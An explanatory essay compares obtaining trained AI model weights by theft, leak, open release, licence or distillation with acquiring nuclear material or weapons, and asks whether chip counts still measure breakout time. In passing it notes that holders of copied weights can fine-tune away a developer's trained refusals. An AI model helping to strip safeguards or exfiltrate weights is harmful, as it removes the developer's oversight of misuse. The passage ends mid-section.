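# Obtaining trained AI model weights instead of training a model

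## Two ways to come to hold a trained model

A state, a company or a smaller group can come to hold a capable AI model by training one or by obtaining one that somebody else has already trained. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how the most advanced systems are trained. A developer collects a vast body of text from the internet, runs it through tens of thousands of AI chips, and finds out only months later what the resulting model can do. An actor that obtains a trained model needs only a copy of a file, so it doesn't need a cluster to train it or have to wait for a training run.

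Many proposals for controlling AI assume that a dangerous actor will have to train its own model. They treat the number of AI chips a country or group holds as the main sign of how soon it could have a dangerous model, much as inspectors watch enrichment plants to judge how soon a country could have a bomb. It is unclear how useful chip counts remain when actors can obtain models that others have trained, and the answer depends on a few terms.

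### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights. The program that uses them is short by comparison, and how the model responds to a question depends on their values. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Nobody writes these values by hand, and nobody can edit them afterwards to give the model a particular goal.

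Training is the computation that sets the weights, which start at more or less random values. For a language model, the computer takes a stretch of text, has the model predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), how much computation training takes depends on the number and arrangement of the weights, the volume and quality of the data, how often the developer reuses the data, and the training algorithm. Analysts measure the total in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. After the main run,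 a developer usually fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, typically with a small fraction of the original computation.

Inference is the use of a finished model. The weights stay fixed while the chips compute an answer to each question. One answer takes far less computation than a training run. Sastry and colleagues point out that most of the world's AI computation still goes to inference, but that is because so many people use the models at once. They suggest that a single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips.

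So the expensive part, training, happens only once per model, however many people use the result later. Copying the weights costs about as much as copying any other large file. A chip's computing power, by contrast, can't be used by two actors at once, and whoever has the chip can keep others off it by cutting the network cable. Many actors can use copies of a trained model at the same time, and one holder can't cut off another this way. The original holder loses nothing physical when someone else gets a copy, and may not notice.

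Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the American research organisation RAND, says in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the weights are valuable because they combine several costly inputs: the computation, the training data, and the developer's algorithmic improvements. Someone who gets the weights gets the product of these inputs without having had any of them. They still need some skill in machine learning, chips for inference, and knowledge of the model's architecture (how the weights fit together into a working network), which the file does not always fully reveal. Nevo considers these requirements small compared with producing the weights.

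Holding a model also differs from having access to one. Developers often keep frontier models, the most capable at a given date, closed. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. None of these controls apply to someone who runs a copy on their own machines, and Nevo adds that they can fine-tune away any refusals the developer trained into the model.

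### Latency and breakout time

Two terms from nuclear policy have come into use for AI. A country is nuclear-latent if it has the expertise, infrastructure, technology and personnel to build nuclear weapons quickly but has not built any. Japan is the usual example. Latency does not require an intention to build weapons, since a country can become latent through an entirely civilian energy programme. In AI, latency means being able to acquire a capability fairly quickly without yet having it. A cloud company with a very large data centre and competent engineers could be latent without ever having trained a frontier model or wanted to.

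Breakout time measures latency. Sastry and colleagues define it, in the nuclear case, as the least time in which a state could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put Iran's at about 12 days. That estimate covers only the material; a working device and a missile to carry it would take longer.

Breakout time has a looser meaning in AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define it as the time an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited AI activity. They ask about several breakout times, such as how long China or North Korea would need to make a chip of a given class, or how long a state would need to build a hidden data centre. A breakout time therefore means little unless its start and end points are specified.

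The choice of starting point can change the result a lot. If the actor has no chips, the clock has to include the time needed to make or buy them and to find a building and a power supply. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses "lead time" for the whole period from planning a new model to deploying it, and notes that frontier developers once got by with renting small amounts of computing power but by the 2020s had to buy chips by the tens of thousands. If the chips are already running, the clock covers only the training interval, the time between having the chips and having a finished model of a given capability. The analyst also has to choose the end point, because AI has no equivalent of the quantity, more or less set by physics, at which the nuclear clock stops. That means naming a capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without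 help, and guessing how much training it takes.

The main reason to borrow the vocabulary is that AI chips share several features with the equipment and material that nuclear inspectors track. Sastry and colleagues name four of these features.

- Large numbers of chips are easy to detect, because a big training cluster fills an industrial building and draws tens of megawatts.
- An owner or a government can withhold chips from particular users.
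- Anyone with access to a data centre can count the chips and look up their specifications.
- Very few companies can make them. The equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers per item, whereas some steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single firm.

They also compare the two production chains. Miners and processors turn ore into yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn yellowcake into low- or high-enriched uranium. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model below or above some level of capability. Each step takes a long time, costs a lot and can be monitored. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore proposes registries of traceable chips and auditable receipts for computation, modeled on nuclear inspections and material accounting.

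Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips the way they treat enriched uranium, which makes the chip the counterpart of the material. Sastry and colleagues instead compare the chip to a centrifuge and the data centre to an enrichment plant, because a chip does the processing and doesn't end up in the product. The centrifuge is the better comparison for questions about time. A plant with more centrifuges enriches a given amount of uranium sooner, and a data centre with more chips should likewise finish a given training run sooner.

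### The claim, and what finished weights do to it

An actor's chip stock is the number of AI chips it holds. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, and a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The claim to be tested is that the more chips an actor holds, the shorter its breakout time.

For a single training run the reasoning is plain arithmetic. If the run needs C operations, the actor has N chips, each chip can perform s operations per second, and the run makes use of a fraction u of that speed, then the training interval is

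$$T = \frac{C}{N \times s \times u}$$

Doubling the number of chips halves the training time, provided the work spreads over all of them. A limit on hardware therefore limits training speed, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second in training, so if the run achieves half that speed, sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. With 1,600 chips it would take two weeks.

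*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the idea from one run to a contest between two countries. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country that pauses its AI development and a rival, six months behind, that continues in secret. Putting more computation into research speeds up progress, but less than proportionally. In Gan's main calibration, four times the computation only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. Both countries' chip stocks keep growing during the pause, with computing power doubling every six months, so a secret advance gets quicker the longer the pause has lasted. Starting when the pause begins, the rival needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Starting two years in, it would need 5.74 months to cover the same distance. A rival that had the leader's computing power from the outset would need 4.4 months. These figures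 describe a scenario, with several inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not offer them as estimates of any real country. They do put numbers on the claim that more chips mean less warning when the gap in capability stays the same.

All of this assumes that the actor trains its own model. If it obtains a trained model instead, C is zero for any capability the model already has, or at most the small amount that some fine-tuning requires, and the training interval no longer depends on the number of chips. The only remaining delay is the time it takes to obtain the weights and start running the model. Chips still determine how many copies the actor can run and how fast.

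Suppose one group has 20,000 chips and is a month away from finishing its training run, while another has 200 chips and yesterday copied a model as good as the one the first group hopes to produce. Ranking them by chip stock would wrongly put the first group ahead, since only the second already has a model that good.

In Gan's model, the rival benefits from the leader's work because methods and ideas gradually spread from the frontier. In the calibration, this spread closes a little over a tenth of the remaining gap each month. A copy of the leader's weights would instead close the gap to the copied model in one step.

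Sastry and colleagues say that nuclear proliferation offers no obvious parallel to a release of weights. Nuclear weapon designs spread easily, but a design has often not been enough to build a weapon. Enriched uranium is much harder to do without, but it can't be copied. Weights can be passed on as easily as a design, and they work like a finished product. Sastry and colleagues think a public release would let one person with moderate machine-learning expertise avoid the computation needed for training. The closest nuclear equivalent would be a state acquiring a complete weapon from another state, but the supplier would then have one fewer. Barnett and Scher accordingly treat securing weights as a separate research problem, alongside monitoring chips.

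### The routes by which weights change hands

Four routes give an actor the weights themselves, and distillation gives it something less.

- *Theft*: an outsider takes the weights against the developer's will, by breaking into its computers or by recruiting someone who works there.
- *Leak*: a person with authorised access lets the file out, on purpose or through carelessness, and it circulates beyond anyone's control.
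- *Open release*: the developer itself publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model.
- *Licensed transfer*: the developer hands the file to a chosen recipient, such as a government or a cloud company, under a contract that limits what the recipient may do with it.
- *Distillation*: an actor trains a model of its own on the answers of another model, without ever holding the other model's weights.

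Theft and leaks can be similar, since the same employee could do either, but they differ in who ends up with the file. A thief is a single new holder with good reason to keep quiet, while a leak can make the model available to everyone, including people who weren't looking for it.

Distillation is a partial case because the actor still has to do a training run. In the formula above, C shrinks but does not reach zero, so the chip stock still affects the time needed, but less. The size of that effect depends on how much computation good answers from a strong model can replace.

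## What the nuclear record shows about buying a weapon instead of making one

The claim about chips is modeled on nuclear inspection, where analysts have always tracked both a country's centrifuges and the uranium it has already enriched. In Iran's case, the uranium stock now matters more than the centrifuges. Their estimates leave out the possibility that a country gets its material, or a whole weapon, from someone else.

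### How analysts estimate breakout time

About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Centrifuges separate the two by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and each pass raises the share of uranium-235 a little. According to *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235, fuel for research reactors can contain 20%, and weapons use about 90%.

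The last stretch of enrichment is shorter than these percentages make it look. Natural uranium has about 7 atoms of uranium-235 in every 1,000. Starting with 1,000 atoms, a plant gets to 4% by removing about 825 atoms of uranium-238. Getting from 4% to 20% means removing another 140, from 20% to 60% about 23, and from 60% to 90% about 4. A real plant also loses some uranium-235 along the way, and the effort isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but when a country holds uranium at 60%, most of the work of reaching 90% is already done.

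The time to make enough material for one weapon is then roughly

$$T = \frac{W}{N \times s}$$

where W is the enrichment work still to do, N is the number of centrifuges, and s is the work each one does per day. This has the same form as the formula for the training interval, with centrifuges in place of chips. The difference lies in the top line. Analysts usually count a model's training computation from zero. Nuclear analysts count from whatever the country has in store, so a stock of enriched uranium shortens the estimate even if the country never adds a centrifuge.

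The work also depends on how much material a weapon needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, sets a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. According to a copy of the agency's table at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that these figures shouldn't be read as the minimum for a bomb. They allow for losses in processing, and the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically short of money. Physics therefore constrains the threshold,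 but the exact number is partly a convention.

### Iran, from one year to one week

The 2015 nuclear deal restricted Iran's declared enrichment capacity and capped its stock at 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. According to the Congressional Research Service, these limits were meant to ensure that, for at least ten years, Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for one weapon at its declared plants. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. By March 2022, a State Department official put the time needed at as little as one week. In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week".

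Returning to the Iran nuclear deal would not have fully restored the old breakout time, which is the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. State Department officials thought it would have stayed under a year, because Iran had meanwhile learned to run more advanced centrifuges.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme, and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The stock of enriched uranium seems to have survived. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, containing some 264 kilograms of uranium-235. That is a little over ten significant quantities, so the IAEA counts it as enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have not been able to verify where it is. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the material lay under rubble and that Iran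 had no plan to recover it, and officials of both countries have said that enrichment has not resumed.

*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources on US estimates of how long Iran would need to build a complete nuclear weapon. The estimate was three to six months before June 2025 and nine months to a year afterwards. A second round of attacks, which began in February 2026, did not change it. The United States mostly attacked conventional targets in that campaign, and few nuclear targets remained that bombs could reach. The report concludes that setting the programme back much further may require destroying or removing Iran's stock of nuclear material.

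These figures were leaked, and outsiders can no longer observe the programme they describe. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that American and Israeli intelligence seem to have judged the June 2025 strikes differently. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know the exact location of Iran's newest enrichment plant or whether the plant held any nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026).

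Even so, the Iranian case shows how an estimate based only on machines can go wrong. A count of working centrifuges in July 2025 would have put Iran many years from a bomb, while the American estimate was a year at most. Such a count leaves out uranium already enriched to 60%. An AI estimate that counts only chips leaves out a fair counterpart to that uranium, a trained model that needs only some fine-tuning to become dangerous.

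To make a weapon from enriched uranium, engineers have to turn it into metal, shape it, surround it with explosives that compress it evenly, and fit the device to a delivery system. When the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was concluded, American intelligence estimated that building the device would take a year and assumed that Iran could do this while it enriched uranium. A State Department official gave the same figure in 2022. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, said "several months" in 2023, without explaining the estimate.

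The one-year breakout estimate under the 2015 deal had another gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covered only declared plants, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though each of the weapon programmes involved ended or came to light before it produced a bomb. The breakout figure was useful in the negotiations because both sides could calculate with it, but it did not fully measure how close Iran was to a weapon.

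### The danger of being nearly there

A country that makes its own nuclear material spends years in which others can see what it is doing and still stop it. In 1981 Israel destroyed the reactor at the centre of Iraq's programme. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines how Iran faced the same problem from October 2023 to January 2025. Until about April 2024, Iran's leaders probably saw their ability to build a bomb quickly as an asset, and it seems to have made Washington more cautious. Later that year, as Iran's allies and missiles lost much of their power to deter, the programme itself needed protection. Iranian officials openly threatened to build a weapon if Israel struck key sites, but Israel struck anyway and the United States joined in.

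Scholars disagree about how typical this is. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that nuclear-latent states are less likely to become targets in a dispute. Fuhrmann argues that latency can deter when the state can make fissile material, has a lot at stake, and runs a programme that is not clearly meant for weapons. Iran arguably met all three conditions, but deterrence failed. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Elizabeth Whitlark expect latency to bring more pressure than protection. Iran's case doesn't refute a statistical tendency, but it shows that the interval can be very dangerous for the state.

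An actor that trains its own frontier model, like a state that builds its own nuclear weapon, gives others time to respond before it finishes. They can see the data centre being built and have months to act. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this when they propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. An actor that copies finished weights gives others no comparable target until it already has the model.

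### What outside help has bought

Several states got nuclear weapons sooner with help from abroad. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counts nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. Three of them, Israel, China and Pakistan, received what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, meaning materials and technology that bear directly on making a bomb. Such help gives the recipient a working design and people who know how to run the plants. It also saves money, and the recipient may have a weapon before other governments have organised any pressure against it.

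France's help to Israel was the most complete. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. Over the next seven years France built it a large reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists, and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. The Soviet Union supplied China with key parts for enrichment and plutonium plants between 1958 and 1960, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

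China's dealings with Pakistan come closest to a purchase of the material itself. According to Kroenig, China transferred significant quantities of highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. The uranium transfer is well reported, but neither government has acknowledged it. Pakistan probably assembled its first weapon in 1990. Politics may explain part of that delay, but Pakistan apparently took several more years even with a design and some ready material.

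Pakistan then became a supplier. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had started its enrichment programme with centrifuge designs he took from a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. From 1987 to 2002 he and a network of middlemen passed centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya also received drawings of a bomb. The transfers are well documented, but how much Pakistan's leaders knew is not. The government has maintained that Khan acted on his own, while Kroenig treats them as transfers by Pakistan.

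The network's customers had mixed results. Iran built a large enrichment industry. North Korea tested a device in 2006, but it used plutonium from its own reactor, so Khan's centrifuges contributed little. Libya gave up its programme without getting an enrichment plant to work. Its failure fits the political scientist Alexander Montgomery's objection that recipients still struggle if they lack the practical knowledge that comes from long experience. Iraq, which had even less information to work from, spent billions and tried one enrichment method after another in the 1980s without producing a weapon.

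Kroenig finds that states that received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to get the bomb, after controlling for other causes. He contrasts Israel with Egypt, which asked the Soviet Union and then China for help from the 1960s on. Both refused, and Egypt still has no nuclear weapon. The finding is plausible but rests on very few cases, and suppliers may have chosen partners that were already determined and competent. Six countries got the bomb without this kind of help.

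### Attempts to get a finished weapon

None of these transfers included a working bomb. The best-known attempt to buy one is poorly documented, and the story depends largely on Mohamed Heikal, an Egyptian newspaper editor close to President Nasser. Heikal said that Muammar Gaddafi sent his deputy to Beijing around 1970 to buy a nuclear weapon, and that Premier Zhou Enlai politely refused.

Reports of an understanding between Saudi Arabia and Pakistan have circulated for decades. In the usual version, Saudi money helped pay for Pakistan's nuclear programme, and Pakistan would supply warheads or nuclear protection if the kingdom needed them. Both governments deny it, and nobody has produced evidence that Pakistan has transferred a warhead to Saudi Arabia. The mutual defence pact they signed in September 2025 revived the question of whether such an understanding exists but did not settle it.

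Three states inherited finished weapons that they had not built, bought or stolen. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, around 1,900 long-range warheads were in Ukraine, some 1,400 in Kazakhstan and about 80 in Belarus, along with many shorter-range weapons. By the end of 1996 all of them had gone to Russia.

Whether Ukraine could have used its share is still in dispute. Ukraine had the weapons on its soil, claimed to own them, and had built some of the missiles in its factories, but the launch codes stayed in Moscow. Some specialists thought Ukrainian engineers could have replaced the Russian controls in perhaps a year or more. Others doubted this and pointed out that warheads need regular servicing, for which Ukraine had no plant. On either view, Ukraine could not simply have fired the missiles in 1992.

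A government that hosts a foreign developer's weights in a data centre is in a partly similar position. If the file is encrypted and the key is elsewhere, the host has the file but can't use it. The similarity ends once someone obtains the key or copies the weights while they are decrypted on the chips, because anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can then run them.

### Why nobody has sold a warhead, and whether the reasons apply to weights

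The reasons for not selling warheads depend partly on what a warhead is physically, and here a weights file differs on almost every point.

| | Warhead | Weights file |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier has afterwards | One warhead fewer | The same file as before |
| What the recipient can pass on | That one warhead | Any number of copies |
| How the owner notices a loss | The count comes up short | Only if the copying leaves traces |
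| Locks | Codes, on many weapons | None, once someone has decrypted it |
| Possible suppliers | Nine governments | The developer and everyone who already has a copy |
| Ageing | Parts decay and need replacement | The file doesn't decay, but newer models overtake it |
| What use requires | A means of delivery and trained people | Chips, electricity and engineers |

A state that wants to buy a nuclear weapon has few possible sellers. Nine governments have nuclear weapons, and the strongest have the most to lose from sharing them. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2010) defines a powerful state as one that could send troops into the recipient's territory. If the recipient gets a bomb, the powerful state can no longer invade it or credibly threaten to. Its allies also need its protection less once they have nuclear weapons. A weaker state gives up none of this, and may gain if the new weapon constrains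 a stronger rival. Kroenig therefore expects nuclear help to come from states that could not invade the recipient, share an enemy with it, and do not depend on a superpower for their security. In his account, money matters much less than people assume.

Soviet help to China only partly fits his argument. The two countries shared an enemy, since Moscow feared an American attack on China, but a superpower with a long land border with the recipient should have refused. The general argument still explains a good deal, and it applies to weights when governments supply them. A government might well give a model to a partner to burden a common rival. But companies make most of the leading models, and some publish weights for reasons unrelated to a balance of power. Each recipient can then supply others, so a shortage of sellers limits the spread of weights much less than the spread of warheads.

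A state with a few dozen warheads would be noticeably weaker after selling one. The United States and Russia have thousands, so the loss of a warhead can't explain why they don't sell. But they would lose the advantage of having something that others lack. A developer that sells a copy of its weights also loses this advantage, even though it keeps the original. The buyer could also resell the file the next day at a lower price. These are good reasons for a developer to keep its best model closed, but they matter little to a thief, who never paid for the training, or to a developer that expects to gain more from wide use of its model than from selling access.

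*Attribution.* If someone used a bought bomb, investigators would start with a short list of possible makers. They could compare traces of the material with what they know of each country's production, and a seller that claimed theft would have to explain a missing warhead. If someone used a copied AI model, investigators would usually see only the effects of what it had done. If they obtained the weights, they could compare them with those of known models and often tell whose model it was, but even a perfect match would identify the developer and not the person who passed on the copy. Once a developer has published a model, there may be thousands of holders, any of whom could be responsible.

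A government that sold a bomb would have to expect retaliation, perhaps with nuclear weapons, if the victim traced the bomb back to it. That fear is weaker with model weights, because the damage might be small or spread out, and the attacker might have managed much of it with some other model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the recognised nuclear powers to hand over weapons, though it did not exist when France helped Israel, and China had not joined it when it helped Pakistan. No treaty in force forbids governments to hand over model weights.

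There may also have been few serious buyers. Kroenig summarises Scott Sagan's three reasons why states want nuclear weapons: security against other states, pressure from domestic groups such as the nuclear establishment, and prestige. A purchased warhead would provide security for a while, but the buyer would depend on the seller for upkeep. It would also do little for scientists who want a programme to run, and it would bring less prestige than building one. An actor that copies a model gives up less, since it can use the copy and go on building its own.

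### Where the comparison holds

The nuclear record is a precedent for weights in one respect, because what spread between states was mostly what people could copy. Centrifuge designs went from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to three more countries, and each supplier could still use them afterward. Enriched uranium moved far less often, and no one has shown that a finished bomb was ever sold. A weights file is as easy to transfer as those designs, but its recipient doesn't face the years of construction that Libya failed to complete.

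The nuclear cases also suggest that a handover has limited value. Countries that received help got a bomb sooner but still needed skilled people, and Ukraine could not immediately use its warheads. Some of this must apply to models too, though less severely. A model also loses its relative value much faster than a warhead. A bomb from the 1960s can still destroy a city, while a leading model may fall behind its successors within months. The copied model keeps the capabilities it had when it was copied, which matters more to someone who wants a particular dangerous capability than to someone who wants to keep up with the leaders.

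The comparison fails most clearly on verification. Nuclear inspectors can count warheads, weigh uranium and seal rooms. Baker argues that states could verify rules on training with methods of similar difficulty if they prepare in time, but he is writing about large numbers of specialised chips. Weights can be copied, so inspectors would have no fixed quantity to count. Fuhrmann describes a kind of deterrence that depends on doubt about whether a latent state already has a bomb. With weights, such doubt would be normal, since any actor with enough hardware to run a model might have a copy. It would also be hard to remove. Ukraine could prove that it had given up its warheads by sending them to Russia, where others could count them on arrival, but an actor that returned or deleted a weights file could not show in the same way that it had kept no copy.

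## What a copied model saves compared with training one

The formula for a single training run covers only part of the time an actor needs to train its own model, because the main run is one of about six steps. Extra chips help much more with some of these steps than with others.

| Step | What it involves | Effect of more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling and powering a cluster | Finding a building and electricity, installing the chips and connecting them | Takes longer |
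| Preparing data | Collecting text and other material, removing junk and duplicates, writing or generating examples | Little change, except where another model generates the examples |
| Trial runs | Training smaller models to find out which methods work | Somewhat shorter: trials can run side by side, but later ones depend on earlier results |
| Main run | Setting the weights of the full-size model | Shorter, almost in proportion |
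| Post-training | Fine-tuning the model and having it practise tasks | Somewhat shorter |
| Testing | Finding out what the model can do and how it misbehaves | Little change where people have to judge the results |

### The steps around the main run

An actor with plenty of chips may still lack a data center to run them in. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), a trade-press report on Epoch's data, gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The figures may differ because a site can start operating in its first building long before the rest is ready. Epoch AI assumes about 150 days between the completion of a building's roof and first operation, while workers fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

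Getting power to a data center can take longer than building it. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an average wait of four years for power in the United States, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the shell.

The AI company xAI avoided much of this. It says it got its Colossus cluster in Memphis running in 122 days. xAI put the cluster in a former factory, and Epoch AI thinks it ran mainly on mobile gas turbines while xAI trained its Grok 4 model there. So a company with enough money can get a large cluster running in about four months if it has a building and doesn't wait for a grid connection.

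More chips make this step harder because they need more power. On Epoch AI's assumptions for Grok 4, each H100 draws about 1.7 kilowatts at full load, including the surrounding hardware and cooling. A cluster of 10,000 needs about 17 megawatts, and a cluster of 100,000 needs about 170. Epoch's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. At the same cost per megawatt, a 170-megawatt site would cost over $6 billion to build and equip.

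Post-training used to be a small addition to the main run, but it has grown. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards successful attempts. Chips do fewer useful operations per second in this phase because they spend much of their time generating the attempts. Dividing the combined operations of the main run and reinforcement learning by the main run's speed therefore underestimates the total training time.

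Testing is the easiest step to cut. An actor that wants a model for an attack has no customers or regulators to satisfy, and may only need to check that the model can do its one intended task.

### The main run and the copy

Take a model that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, trained on 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation (the fraction of that speed the run really uses). By the formula for a single run, the main run takes

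$$T = \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 1.25 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

That is about 145 days. With 10,000 chips the same run takes about four years.

The inputs are illustrative but fairly close to a real case. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 246 million chip-hours, compared with 347 million chip-hours in the example. To do that much computation in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at well over half the assumed speed. That is high for a large cluster, unless much of the work used less precise arithmetic, which these chips do faster. Epoch warns that its figures rest largely on vague statements by xAI, so one of them may be wrong.

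The length of a training run depends heavily on utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% utilisation for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At those rates, the run on 100,000 chips would take between 165 and 386 days. An analyst who knows exactly how many chips an actor has could still misjudge the length of the run by a factor of two.

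The copy needs a different calculation. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, and a steady connection of one gigabit per second moves it in

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{9}} = 8{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 2.2 hours. This figure is illustrative too, and the 145 days and the 2.2 hours do not describe one real model. A developer may store each weight in two bytes, which doubles the time, and a thief may deliberately send the file slowly to avoid attention. But the gap is so wide that such details hardly matter. At a hundredth of the speed, ten megabits per second, the transfer takes a little over nine days. For the copy to take as long as the run on 100,000 chips, the connection would have to be slower than about 0.64 megabits per second, which is slow even for an old home line.

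The 2.2 hours cover only the transfer. A thief may spend months getting past the developer's defences, and a buyer may spend as long negotiating a contract. Extra chips would not shorten either delay.

### Experiments and failed runs

A developer spends more on the work leading up to a final training run than on the run itself. That work includes trying out methods at several smaller scales, generating artificial data, testing ideas that may not work, and training some models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The figure was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

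All three shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's would fall to about 12% without its Hailuo models, and Denain and Wu could only estimate that the largest of these cost between $5 million and $51 million. The shares are also of spending, and experiments probably make up a smaller share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more during experiments while researchers fix errors and restart failed jobs.

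Few cost figures exist for single training runs at the frontier. Epoch estimates that Grok 4's training cost $490 million, at a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour. Poleg charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier* and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

A developer's whole research budget is much larger than the cost of a final training run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing of all kinds in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending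 is increasing by 4x per year* puts total computing spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. None of these figures separates final runs from experiments, and nobody outside the company can say how much was spent on any one model. But an actor that copies a frontier model probably avoids billions of dollars of spending, rather than the hundreds of millions that the cost of the final run alone would suggest.

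The experiments also take time. If an actor did all its research on the same 100,000 chips, and the final run's share of chip time matched its share of spending at these three companies, the whole programme, including the 145-day final run, would take 1.8 to 4.1 years. This probably overestimates the time an actor behind the frontier would need, because a company's research budget also pays for work on later models, and a follower can learn from others what works.

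How much a follower can skip is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes two cases in which others followed quickly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although its developer had published only limited information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several rivals followed within months. But even a follower that understands the method perfectly has to do its own training run, which the essay assumes takes three months for the sake of argument. In practice, the follower first has to find out which parts of the method matter. MiniMax and Z.ai both trail the frontier but spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that imitation does not save most of the research.

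An actor that copies the weights skips the experiments, the failed runs and the final training run, but it doesn't get most of the knowledge the developer gained from them. The weights result from the choices that worked and contain little trace of what the developer tried and dropped. If the actor later wants to train a better model from scratch, it still has to do much of its own research.

### Why later builders need less time

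Researchers keep finding methods and data that produce the same capability with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, with a range of two to six. At those rates, the actor with 10,000 chips would need a main run of the following lengths, in days, to reach the same capability.

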